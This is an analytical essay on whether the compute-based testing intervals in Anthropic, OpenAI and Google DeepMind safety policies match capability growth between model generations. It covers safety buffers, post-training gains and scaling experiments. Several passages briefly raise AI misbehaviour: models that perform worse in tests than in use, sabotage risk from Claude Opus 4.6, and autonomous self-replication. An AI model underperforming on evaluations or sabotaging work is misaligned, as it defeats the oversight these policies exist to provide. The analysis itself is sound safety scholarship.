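# Whether Fourfold to Sixfold Effective-Compute Intervals Match the Capability Gains Between AI Model Generations

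## What the intervals are and what it would mean for them to fit

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models publish policies on how they will look for dangerous abilities in those models and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an overview by METR, the non-profit that introduced the idea. Most of the twelve depend on capability thresholds, which are the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer says its existing safeguards are no longer enough. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

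Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out how near a model is to such a threshold, but they cannot run them continuously. Anthropic (2023) gave three practical reasons in the first version of its policy: models come in discrete sizes, testing one halfway through training takes effort, and a serious evaluation takes a long time because testers will probably have to fine-tune the model (train it a little further on the task at hand) to see what it can do. A model might therefore pass the threshold unnoticed between tests. If that happened, Anthropic planned to lock down access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and call in its chief executive and head of security to decide whether to delete them.

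To reduce this risk, developers set an assessment interval, the amount of growth after which they must repeat the full set of tests. They also set an alert threshold somewhat below the capability threshold, and act when a model's test results reach it. The gap between the two thresholds is the safety buffer.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a closer guide than the calendar to how fast models are changing. A developer that tests once a quarter would test as often when it trains nothing new as when it trains a model with ten times as much compute as ever before. A developer also knows a training run's compute in advance, so it can plan when to stop and test during the run. If training methods haven't changed, a run with sixteen times the compute of the last tested model reaches two stops under a fourfold rule, at 4x and 16x.

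### Effective compute

Researchers keep finding ways to get an equally good model from fewer operations. A raw count of operations misses this large source of progress, but effective compute includes it. Suppose a company's established method needs 10^25 operations to produce a model with a certain score. Its researchers then find a method that is twice as efficient, and a new model reaches the same score after 5 × 10^24 operations. The new model's effective compute is still 10^25, because the old method would have needed that many operations, so no new assessment is due. If the company next uses 2 × 10^25 operations with the better method, effective compute rises to 4 × 10^25, and a fourfold rule requires an assessment even though the operation count is only twice what the old method used.

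A company can't know in advance how much more efficient a new method is, so it has to work backwards from performance. It trains a series of models with the old method, plots their performance against compute, and reads off the curve how much compute the old method would have needed to match the new model. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that performance could be measured by cross-entropy loss, roughly how badly a model predicts the next word in unseen text. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 described a single metric that is built from scaling laws (fitted curves that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute) and also accounts for algorithmic progress. It estimated that a sixfold increase in this metric would correspond to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. That fits the common rule of thumb that compute grows with model size times the amount of data.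 If both grow by the same factor, a sixfold increase in compute raises each by √6, or about 2.45.

In 2025, Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute more exactly, as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what it would get by training the baseline model with K times as much compute. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mix of material such as coding and science, but it called the method an open research question and said the company might replace the metric.

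Anthropic's 2023 definition of effective compute included improvements in fine-tuning, but its 2025 definition covered only pretrained models, meaning models at the end of their main training run. Post-training comes after that run and includes further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results). It can add a lot of ability for little compute, as can better prompts and better software tools around a model. Anthropic wrote that it had no metric for these gains and therefore counted them in months, which is why a compute interval usually comes with a time limit.

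### The three commitments and what became of them

In the beta version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI (2023) promised to test often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. It set no calendar limit on testing. Anthropic required a full evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including increases in the middle of a training run, and another every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind said only that it was "aiming to" test at every sixfold increase and for every three months of fine-tuning progress.

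OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) read very differently from the same companies' earlier texts.

| Developer and date | Assessment interval | Time limit | Safety buffer | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | None | None stated | No multiple or time limit in version 2 (April 2025) |
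| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | 3 months | 6x | October 2024: 4x kept, limit extended to 6 months, 6x buffer dropped. No compute trigger in version 3.4 (July 2026) |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6x or 3 months | Version 3.1 (April 2026) keeps alert thresholds and a buffer, without numbers |

OpenAI's second version ties testing to deployment. The testing covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances the frontier, and smaller updates that prove unexpectedly capable. OpenAI tests a checkpoint during development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The appended list of twelve key changes does not mention that the twofold rule was dropped.

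Anthropic kept the fourfold rule longer, though it changed how the rule was used. Under the 2025 text, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. Either a fourfold gain on automated tests or six months of accumulated post-training was a sign of this. Anthropic probably dropped the rule in February 2026 with version 3.0, which the change log describes as a comprehensive rewrite; no later entry mentions the rule. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but it sets no numerical threshold for this.

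Google DeepMind has kept the most of its original design. It assesses each new frontier model before the first external release, and assesses later versions if they have material capability gains that could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. It must still set alert thresholds low enough that a model reaching one will not reach the critical level before the next assessment. If progress speeds up, it may test more often or move the alert threshold.

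These later texts no longer use any of the three multiples as a trigger. The problem the multiples were meant to solve remains, because a company that tests before each release still has an interval between tests. That interval is however much its models have grown since the last test, and nobody has set it in advance.

An example about the pace of research in Anthropic's 2026 policy gives a rough idea of what the multiples mean in calendar time. In the example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. The figures are illustrative, not measured, but at that rate a twofold interval would last a little under four months, a fourfold one about seven and a half, and a sixfold one nearly ten. A three-month limit would be reached before any of them, so the compute multiples would matter mainly when a company makes a sudden large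 jump in a single run.

### The condition for a safe interval

Whether an interval is short enough depends on the buffer and on what happens after the main training run. Let r be the assessment interval and b the safety buffer. Let p be the gain from post-training methods that appear between one assessment and the next, converted into the growth in effective compute that would have had the same effect. If the capability threshold lies at an effective compute of T, the alert threshold lies at T/b. The worst case is a model that comes in just below the alert threshold, so that nobody acts. By the next assessment further training may have multiplied its effective compute by r, and new post-training methods may have added the equivalent of another factor p. The model could then stand as high as r × p × T/b. That is no higher than T only if

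**r × p ≤ b**

With Anthropic's original figures, 4 × p may not exceed 6, so post-training could contribute a factor p of at most 1.5 between assessments. A factor of 2 would bring the total increase to 8, which exceeds the buffer of 6 and would put the model a third beyond the threshold. The practical limit is lower than 1.5, because Anthropic explained that it made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue during evaluations, and any growth in those weeks uses up the same margin.

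Read literally, Google DeepMind's figures leave no such margin. Its first framework called for warning tests that a model would pass before it came within 6x of effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the critical level. With r and b both equal to 6, p would have to be 1, meaning no post-training progress. The wording also allows a reading in which the tests had to leave room for both kinds of growth at once. The buffer would then be 6 × p, and the condition would hold exactly. The condition cannot be checked for OpenAI, because a twofold interval requires a buffer of at least 2 × p and the company stated none.

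The time limits affect the condition through p. If post-training improves at a steady rate, going from three months to six squares its contribution, so a gain of 1.3x per quarter becomes 1.69x over six months, above the 1.5 that Anthropic's original buffer allowed. But by the time the limit was six months, Anthropic had dropped the sixfold figure because it judged the science of evaluation too immature to support one. It instead required a case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible post-training, along with informal forecasts of how the model would do in the next round of tests. If a model came out barely below a threshold, the responsible officer could also limit further training to less than 4x. This reduces r when b looks small, which seems sensible but depends on someone recognising that b is small.

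Only post-training methods that come later belong in p, because the assessment itself should cover those that already exist. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a model as dangerous if it could cross the threshold with extra post-training that cost less than 1% of its training, and Google DeepMind counted any fine-tuning and supporting software that it could reasonably foresee. But this assumes good elicitation, meaning that testers manage to draw out everything the model can do. If they fall short, the model was nearer the threshold than its score suggested, and the shortfall reduces the buffer exactly as a larger p would.

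### Two ways in which an interval can fail

The condition is stated in multiples of compute, but the developer cares about harm. It is therefore useful only if equal multiples of effective compute produce roughly predictable gains in dangerous capability. To place an alert threshold sixfold below the danger line, a developer has to know, before building the model that crosses the line, how a model with a sixth of the effective compute would score on its tests. Whether capability is that predictable is an empirical question, and there are two ways it might not be.

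The interval may be too coarse. In this case effective compute does track dangerous capability, but capability can rise steeply over a short range of compute, and a model can pass through most of that range between two tests. For example, if a task has twenty steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in about 1% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in about 36%. Modest progress on each step can therefore appear as a sudden jump on the whole task. More frequent testing or a wider buffer would address this. Anthropic suggested both in 2023 for more dangerous levels of capability, and gave testing at every twofold increase as an example.

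Alternatively, compute may be the wrong measure. A model may gain a lot of dangerous ability while its effective compute barely grows, in which case neither a 2x nor a 6x trigger would go off. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, may be an example. OpenAI described the general pattern in 2025, when it wrote that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Effective compute can also grow while the dangerous ability stays the same, perhaps because the new training went into something unrelated. That wastes testers' time and makes the multiple a poor guide to the next model.

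If the interval is too coarse, abilities rise steeply with effective compute, but models with equal effective compute still have roughly equal abilities, whereas if the measure is wrong, their abilities differ widely. How often the second pattern appears also depends on how effective compute is defined. If the definition is based on loss over general text, a model can become much better at finding software vulnerabilities, for example, with hardly any change in its effective compute. If it is based on tests close to the danger in question, as Anthropic proposed in 2025, large gains during pretraining will register almost by definition. However, the developer then needs a reliable curve of compute against performance on those tests, and the measure still excludes gains from post-training.

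## The reasons developers gave and the objections to them

All three companies gave some reason in their policies for testing repeatedly, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave a reason for having a buffer, but none explained why it chose its multiple, such as 4 instead of 3 or 8. Critics have therefore mostly questioned two assumptions that any explanation would need, namely that dangerous abilities grow gradually with compute and that a developer can tell how far a model is from becoming dangerous.

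### Anthropic's limit on overshoot

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy that regular tests would limit how far a model could overshoot a threshold before anyone noticed. Any fixed interval does this to some extent. Choosing fourfold over tenfold requires some idea of how much danger a fourfold increase can add, and Anthropic does not seem to have had one. In the same policy, it judged that Claude 2, its best model at the time, showed early signs of dangerous abilities. It wrote that it was "unclear how much scale-up would be required" for a model to pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but it saw a real chance that the next generation would pose one.

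The sixfold buffer raises the same difficulty, which Anthropic dealt with in its sample tests for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help). Anthropic listed five tasks of the kind that would take an expert two to eight hours, such as adding an administration page to Flask, a widely used open-source web framework. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing at least half of the tasks triggered the alert. Anthropic called this 50% threshold conservative and presented it as its way of implementing the buffer.

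Both choices add caution. A model that succeeds on only one try in ten has about a 65% chance of passing a task under the ten-try rule. But this caution is measured in success rates. To call it a sixfold buffer, Anthropic would have needed evidence that a model that passes half the tasks would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous, and the policy contains no such estimate.

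It is also unclear whether the alert threshold was below the dangerous level in this domain. The body of Anthropic's policy defined the dangerous level as a 50% success rate on the tasks in the appendix, and the appendix used the same figure for the alert. Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (Responsible Scaling Policy), accused the company of relabelling the dangerous level as the alert threshold when it tested Claude 3 Opus, but he withdrew the charge after an exchange in the comments. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy explained there that the alert threshold is supposed to be the score above which the company can no longer rule out the dangerous ability. Another commenter took the dangerous level to be a 50% success rate over all tasks of that kind, with the appendix's five as a sample, and concluded that the five made a poor warning test. The arithmetic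 supports this conclusion. If the five are a random sample, a model that would pass exactly half of all such tasks has an even chance of passing two or fewer, which would not trigger the alert.

The sixfold figure also worked as a maximum. If an alert went off and Anthropic concluded the test had left a margin of more than 6x, the company could classify the test as overly conservative, write a new one and resume training, provided it had confirmed that the model was not close to dangerous. A commenter on Anthropic's announcement of the 2024 revision objected that this allowed the company to "retroactively declare red lines green". The clause is defensible, since a badly calibrated test would otherwise stop training for no reason. But using it requires an estimate of the margin in multiples of compute, and within about a year Anthropic had found it couldn't make such estimates with confidence.

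In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one unnamed domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It lacked techniques for predicting the buffer confidently, so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. The company considered the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving "more smoothly with scale", but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The clause about smooth improvement is the closest Anthropic came to claiming that its interval suited the growth of dangerous abilities, but it concerned the models of 2024 and Anthropic gave no data to support it.

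### Google DeepMind's footnote and the assumption of continuity

Google DeepMind's only quantitative remark about the size of its sixfold step was a footnote equating it with a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. The footnote converts one measure of input into another, so a seemingly modest increase in size could still let a model carry out a cyber attack that was beyond its predecessor. Google DeepMind called the figure a rough estimate and noted that effective compute and model size have no direct relationship.

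Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps if inputs such as compute and research effort grow fairly smoothly. The assumption is about smoothness relative to those inputs, not to time, so it allows for very fast progress in a given year. This is the right sort of continuity to assume for a scheme that measures its intervals in effective compute.

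Even if the assumption is true, it does not support the number 6. The gain between two points on a continuous curve shrinks towards zero as the points move closer together, so some interval must be short enough, but continuity does not determine how short because the curve can still be steep. In the earlier example of the twenty-step task, modest progress on each step produces a large but continuous rise on the whole task. Whether a model needs twice or twenty times the compute to make that progress is an empirical question. The assumption also concerns general capabilities, which are in effect averages over many tasks. An average can rise smoothly while individual tasks go abruptly from failure to success, as long as they do so at different times, and capability thresholds usually depend on a handful of particular tasks.

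In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue that developers should justify premises like these when they use tests to forecast danger. Developers usually test for precursors, simpler abilities that a model should acquire before the dangerous one. These tests give useful warning only if the model needs the precursor first, the testers manage to elicit it, and the gap between the two abilities is large enough for a developer to notice the precursor before the dangerous ability arrives. Barnett and Thiergart say that developers assume this gap and ought to argue for it. They want regulators to make developers state and justify such assumptions, and to halt development where the justification is inadequate.

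Barnett and Thiergart's objection applies quite directly to Google DeepMind's first framework. Google DeepMind promised warning tests that it was "confident" a model would pass before coming within 6x of the critical level, but it didn't say what this confidence would be based on. It did call the framework exploratory and planned to forecast when models would reach the critical levels. If an alert came before safeguards were ready, it planned to pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as building more precise tests. A pause is a good response to an alert, but it doesn't help in the case that worries Barnett and Thiergart, where the precursor and the dangerous ability are so close together that both appear between one test and the next.

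### SaferAI's case for testing at every doubling

OpenAI's stated aim in 2023 was to catch any non-trivial change in capability. Testing at every doubling serves this aim better than testing at every fourfold increase, but OpenAI did not show that a doubling is small enough either. In January 2024 SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, argued for the shorter interval in comments to OpenAI. It cited research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, and said this ability emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. If one ability that changes a model's risks can appear over 5x, another might appear over 3x or less. SaferAI therefore called Anthropic's fourfold approach "potentially unsafe" and OpenAI's doubling the wiser choice, "if they're able to stick to it".

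SaferAI claimed only that an ability could emerge faster. How much this counts against a given interval depends on how many tests would fall inside the range of compute over which the ability emerges. If that range spans a factor of w and the developer tests at every factor of r, then on average log w / log r tests fall inside it. When this number is below 1, it is also the probability that any test falls inside the range. Both results assume that the range is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests on a logarithmic scale.

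| Range over which the ability emerges | Testing every 2x | Testing every 4x | Testing every 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 2 or 3 tests inside | 1 or 2 tests inside | 10% chance of no test inside |
| 3x | 1 or 2 tests inside | 21% chance of no test inside | 39% chance of no test inside |
| 2x | 1 test inside | 50% chance of no test inside | 61% chance of no test inside |

SaferAI's real example is a fairly mild problem for Anthropic's fourfold interval. If an ability takes a fivefold increase in compute to emerge, at least one test will take place while it is emerging, although the only such test might come near the beginning, when there is little to see. The hypothetical 3x case is worse, with about one chance in five that the ability is absent at one test and complete at the next. Google DeepMind published its sixfold figure four months after SaferAI's comments, and at that interval even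 the fivefold ability could occasionally emerge entirely between tests.

A defender of the wider intervals can answer that the buffer exists for this situation, because the alert should go off well before the ability is complete. But the buffer is hardest to build for an ability that emerges steeply. A model with a sixth of the effective compute and a much weaker model would both score near zero on a direct test of the ability, so the developer couldn't tell from the score that the ability was close. The developer has to set its alert on some simpler precursor, and again faces Barnett and Thiergart's question about the distance between the precursor and the ability. Doubling the number of tests doesn't remove this problem, but it means a smaller distance is enough.

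SaferAI also pointed out a different weakness in OpenAI's rule. It expected that within a year of a model's release, people would have better post-training methods than any the evaluators had tried, and it suggested that OpenAI test every three months, as Anthropic did. Suppose that a developer measures effective compute on pretraining alone and that post-training adds the equivalent of 3x a year, a figure Anthropic used informally. After a year without a test, a model that stopped just short of a doubling would be almost six times ahead of the last model tested. OpenAI's rule, nominally the strictest of the three, would then have allowed as much growth as Google DeepMind's.

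OpenAI kept the twofold rule in its policy for about sixteen months, then removed it in version 2 without giving a reason. It may have found the tests too expensive, found the measure unreliable, or reorganised its testing around releases. Whatever the reason, OpenAI did not meet SaferAI's condition that it stick to the rule.

### Fewer tests or better tests

When Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six in October 2024, it said the quarterly schedule had forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. Its most recent round had finished three days late, and Anthropic defended the delay by saying the teams had used the time to improve elicitation. Even so, some of the tests had lacked basic techniques, either chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, or best-of-N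 sampling, in which the model produces several attempts and the testers use the best one.

This is a serious argument, because a rushed test uses up the safety buffer just as a late one does. If post-training improves by 3x a year, moving from quarterly to six-monthly tests lets a model gain roughly another 1.3x between tests. The change is therefore worthwhile if the more thorough tests reveal abilities equivalent to more than 1.3x of effective compute that the quarterly tests would have missed. That seems plausible for Anthropic in 2024. As Stein-Perlman noted, Anthropic acknowledged in its report on Claude 3 that it had probably under-elicited the model substantially, and that better prompting, software tools and fine-tuning could raise its abilities "quite substantially". Anthropic nevertheless thought it unlikely that it had underestimated its models by much. Stein-Perlman did not believe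 this, though he agreed that better elicitation would probably not have carried the models over a threshold. The employee who replied to him likewise said that the testers had missed a good deal but that the models were a long way from the thresholds.

Anthropic objected to the burden of testing on a fixed schedule, which gives little indication of how burdensome a smaller compute step would be. In the company's later illustration, where effective compute grows ninefold in a year, a doubling takes almost four months. A twofold rule would then have required about three assessments a year, against four under the three-month limit that Anthropic was already trying to meet. A twofold rule with a six-month limit would have required less testing than the schedule it replaced and caught sudden jumps sooner. Anthropic had earlier suggested testing at every doubling for more dangerous levels of capability,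 but in 2024 it kept the fourfold step and did not discuss alternatives.

Stein-Perlman thought that six months was fine for now. He expected it to become uncomfortable once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster, because a company would then be releasing a model based on tests of an earlier one. He preferred testing the final model before release, but acknowledged that such tests are costly, delay the release and tempt companies to rush.

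Stein-Perlman was less happy with the drafting. The 2024 text said Anthropic would "routinely" run a preliminary assessment to find out whether a model had reached either limit, but did not define how often. If Anthropic checked every two months, it could find nothing due at five and a half months and not check again until seven and a half. It aimed to finish the full assessment and decision within about a month, so the decision might come eight and a half months after the previous round. The Anthropic employee replied that the policy already required a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman accepted that this was surely the intention and said he mostly minded the ambiguity because it made the commitment hard to state and compare with other companies' commitments. Another commenter defended the new wording. The old rule seemed to require each round to be finished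 within three months of the last, which is awkward when nobody knows how long the tests will take, and presumably explains the three-day violation.

### The buffer with Anthropic's own estimate of post-training

The longer limit's effect on the safety margin depends on p, the gain from new post-training methods between assessments. Anthropic's 2024 policy contains a value for p, although the company did not use it for this purpose. In a footnote on how fast AI had advanced since 2018, Anthropic informally estimated that post-training contributed about 3x a year, as one factor in an estimated 35x a year from all sources.

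If the gains compound steadily at 3x a year, they grow by a factor of 3^(1/4), or about 1.3, in three months and √3, or about 1.7, in six months. In the worst case, the model also uses its full fourfold allowance of training growth. Multiplying these factors by four gives a total of about 5.3 with a three-month limit and about 6.9 with a six-month limit, so only the three-month limit stays within a sixfold buffer.

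The policy was never in that position, because Anthropic extended the limit and removed the buffer in the same revision. Nothing it published connects the two changes. Under the old standard, a six-month limit with a fourfold step would have required a buffer of about 7x. Anthropic could also have kept the old buffer with a six-month limit by shortening the step to a little under 3.5x. These adjustments are small, which suggests the real obstacle was the one Anthropic named, that it did not know how to tell a 6x buffer from a 7x one.

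The conclusion depends on the informal estimate. Stein-Perlman suspected that 3x a year might be too high, and the table shows how much difference a lower rate would make.

| Post-training gain per year | Worst-case growth, three-month limit | Worst-case growth, six-month limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4.8x | 5.7x |
| 3x | 5.3x | 6.9x |
| 5x | 6.0x | 8.9x |

The old buffer would have been large enough if post-training added no more than 2.25x a year with a six-month limit, or about 5x a year with a three-month limit, so with the shorter limit the original scheme could tolerate a large error in the estimate. But at 3x a year, it left little time for the tests themselves. The margin between 5.3 and 6 is about 14%, which a training run that has gone on for three months at a steady pace would use up in about thirteen days. Anthropic's later target for testing and deciding was about a month. A company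 that kept training during that month, as the buffer was supposed to allow, could have exceeded the buffer in the worst case.

These are worst cases, and they require a model to grow fourfold in pretraining within the same few months. At the average pace Anthropic estimates, six months of progress from every source would come to just under 6x. The danger is that a company makes one unusually large jump.

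Google DeepMind's numbers are worse. Its framework, read literally, makes the buffer no larger than the sixfold interval. After three months of growth at 3x a year, the worst case is 6 × 1.32 = 7.9, about a third more than the buffer.

SaferAI raised a further problem, which arises because buffers are measured separately for each dangerous ability. If a developer adjusts a model until it falls just below every alert, that model might be more dangerous overall than one that exceeds a single alert and is weak elsewhere. SaferAI thought that only very large buffers would prevent this. It also feared that repeated adjustment would select for models that perform worse in tests than in use. It tentatively suggested working out scaling laws for the dangerous abilities themselves, so that a developer could predict before a training run when a model would cross a threshold. These laws would also give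 developers a measured basis for choosing one interval over another, which all three companies lacked.

### Why Anthropic abandoned fixed triggers

Anthropic gave reasons for its 2026 rewrite, but they mostly concern parts of the policy other than the testing interval. Its main argument was that if one careful developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This helps explain why Anthropic no longer promises to keep to its full list of safety measures whatever its competitors do. It has no bearing on how often the company should test its models, because testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute doesn't require a long pause.

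A second argument comes closer to explaining the change. Anthropic wrote that AI was developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations would determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that it preferred to require a strong overall argument for safety. In 2024, it had similarly explained that predefined tests may miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. If the tests keep changing, a buffer defined by a score on them loses its meaning. But a rule about when to test does not depend on which tests the company uses, and neither the introduction to the 2026 policy nor its section on the new Risk Reports explains why Anthropic removed the fourfold trigger.

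Anthropic's experience with its latest models may supply a better reason than the policy does. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It chose to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. Intervals are most useful while models are clearly below a threshold. Once a company can no longer rule out by testing that a model has crossed one, it learns little from running the same tests at 2x instead of 4x, and would do better to assume that the ability is present and examine its safeguards.

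The usual objection to this kind of flexibility is that it leaves the decision to people with an interest in the outcome. Commenters on Anthropic's 2024 announcement had already raised it. One complained that the company had replaced specific test results with the judgement of its own executives, and asked why a year of experience should lead to vaguer commitments. Another reader pointed out that the first policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the chief executive could veto a finding that a model was safe but could not simply declare it safe. The first commenter then retracted part of the complaint, but maintained that the conditions for acting had become less objective.

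The 2026 rules leave even more to Anthropic's judgment. Anthropic must publish a discussion of an internally deployed model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. For a public release, the condition is that Anthropic judges the model significantly more capable. The fourfold rule was less objective than it looked, because, as Stein-Perlman observed, companies infer effective compute from noisy benchmark results rather than measuring it directly, and Anthropic did this for its own models. But the rule did require the company to test at a point it had set before anyone had seen the new model's results.

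## Scaling experiments: how far ability moves when compute grows four to six times

The cleanest way to measure how much ability a fourfold or sixfold increase in compute adds is to train models on increasing amounts of compute, with the same method and data, and test each one. Researchers have done this many times, but mostly with small or several-year-old models and on harmless tasks such as adding numbers. Their results still give some idea of how steeply ability can rise from compute alone.

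### In-context learning and the fivefold figure

SaferAI based its case for testing at every doubling on an experiment at Anthropic. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 language models, from one-layer toys to a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers saved copies of each model during training and measured how much better each copy predicted the 500th token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage than the 50th. A model that learns from what it is reading should do better late in the passage.

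Early in training, the models predicted late tokens only slightly better than early ones. The difference was under 0.15 nats, so they typically gave a correct late token at most about 1.16 times the probability they gave a correct early one. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose to about 0.4 nats, or 1.5 times the probability, and it stayed there for the rest of training.

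Olsson and colleagues traced the rise to induction heads, small circuits that find the previous occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has already mentioned "Captain Ahab", an induction head makes "Ahab" more likely the next time "Captain" appears. The circuit normally needs two layers, and one-layer models never showed the rise. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models showed it too. Removing the induction heads from the smallest models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For the large models, the evidence is only that induction heads and in-context learning appeared at the same time.

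SaferAI said that this ability emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, but the paper's text gives no such figure. At a fixed model size, compute grows in proportion to the number of training tokens, so going from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens doubles it. For the small models, the paper also gives a range of 1 to 3 billion tokens, a threefold increase. SaferAI may have read a wider range off the charts. The researchers saved copies of the larger models only at each doubling, so a rise that took a twofold increase in compute would usually look as if it took a fourfold increase.

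The correction helps SaferAI's argument, because an ability that emerges over a doubling of compute has at least a 50% chance of appearing entirely between two tests spaced 4x or 6x apart in compute.

However, those odds apply only if the rise happens somewhere between two tests, and this one didn't. In the large models, it came 1–2% of the way through training. If a developer trains a new model with four times the compute of the last one it assessed, the new model passes through the rise after using 4–8% of its predecessor's compute, long before the first required test. Both models would already have the ability when assessed, and none of the three companies' intervals would have led to a test during the rise.

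Among the finished full-scale models, the largest had a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, yet both scored about 0.4 nats. Olsson and colleagues found this strange. They suggested that the same 0.4 nats is a greater achievement for a large model, because it already predicts early tokens well and has less left to gain. The score therefore probably misses some of the difference between models. Still, testing finished models at fourfold steps would have shown almost no change in the score, even though it changed abruptly within a single training run.

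The experiment shows that an ability can form over a doubling of compute within one training run. It is weak evidence that a frontier model would gain a dangerous ability as quickly late in training, because it tested one very basic ability and the researchers trained each model once. Most of the models also saw the same data in the same order, so their agreement on timing is weaker evidence than 34 independent confirmations would be.

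Barnett and Thiergart point out that a precursor and a dangerous ability could arise together if both depend on some third factor, which bears on the choice of interval. Induction heads are a harmless example of how this might happen. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found individual heads that copied random text and also either matched words across English, French and German or sorted examples by an abstract rule. A tester who used literal copying as the warning sign for translation might have had no warning. Olsson and colleagues hand-picked these few heads, though, and didn't show that the two abilities appeared at the same moment.

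When an ability appears also depends on the training set-up, not just on compute. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on a minimal task. The time until an induction head appeared grew with the square of the length of text the model read at once, so doubling that length would make the ability take about four times as long to appear. If real models behaved the same way, one routine design choice could shift when an ability appears by as much as Anthropic's interval.

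### A task of ten steps

A model's loss usually falls smoothly as compute grows, but steady progress on each step of a task can produce a steep rise in the success rate on the whole task. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability q, it completes the task with probability q^10, so raising q from 0.80 to 0.90 raises the success rate from 11% to 35%.

Whether this can happen within one assessment interval depends on how much compute it takes to reduce the errors. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) assumes that the loss per step, −ln q, shrinks by a constant factor each time the scale grows by a constant factor (a power law). When errors are rare, this loss is close to the error rate. The probability of completing the ten-step task is exp(−10 × loss per step). The table applies both relationships,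 with training compute as the measure of scale, to a model that starts with q = 0.80 and therefore completes the task 11% of the time.

| Compute needed to halve the loss per step | Success after 2x | Success after 4x | Success after 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 33% | 57% | 69% |
| 4x | 21% | 33% | 40% |
| 10x | 16% | 23% | 27% |
| 100x | 13% | 16% | 18% |

The same fourfold increase in compute can add five percentage points or forty-six. A developer needs to know which row applies before it can say that an interval is short enough, and the row may differ between biology and hacking.

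The formula also limits how suddenly success can rise. Going from 1% to 50% requires the loss per step to fall by a factor of 6.6, however many steps the task has. Extra steps make the rise begin at a higher level of compute, but no steeper on a logarithmic scale. If the loss halves with every fourfold increase in compute, going from 1% to 50% takes 44 times as much compute. Even if the loss halves with every doubling, which would be very fast, the rise takes 6.6 times as much, so a developer that tests at every 4x or 6x increase would run at least one test during the rise.

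So compounding across many steps is a poor explanation for an ability that is absent at one test and complete at the next. A rise that fast would require another cause, such as a new circuit that improves many steps at once.

That one test might still miss the ability. Suppose the dangerous level is 50% success on the ten-step task, and the developer tests a model with a sixth of the compute needed to reach it. If the loss halves with every 4x increase in compute, the weaker model succeeds 18% of the time, and a modest number of attempts will reveal the ability. If the loss halves with every 2x, the model succeeds once in 64 attempts. The developer would then have about a 15% chance of seeing a success in ten attempts, and would need about 190 attempts for a 95% chance.

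All of this assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say this is untrue, though they find the approximation good enough to reproduce the shape of published results. Real models can do worse than the formula predicts, for instance when they cannot do one of the steps at all, or better if they notice and correct a mistake.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

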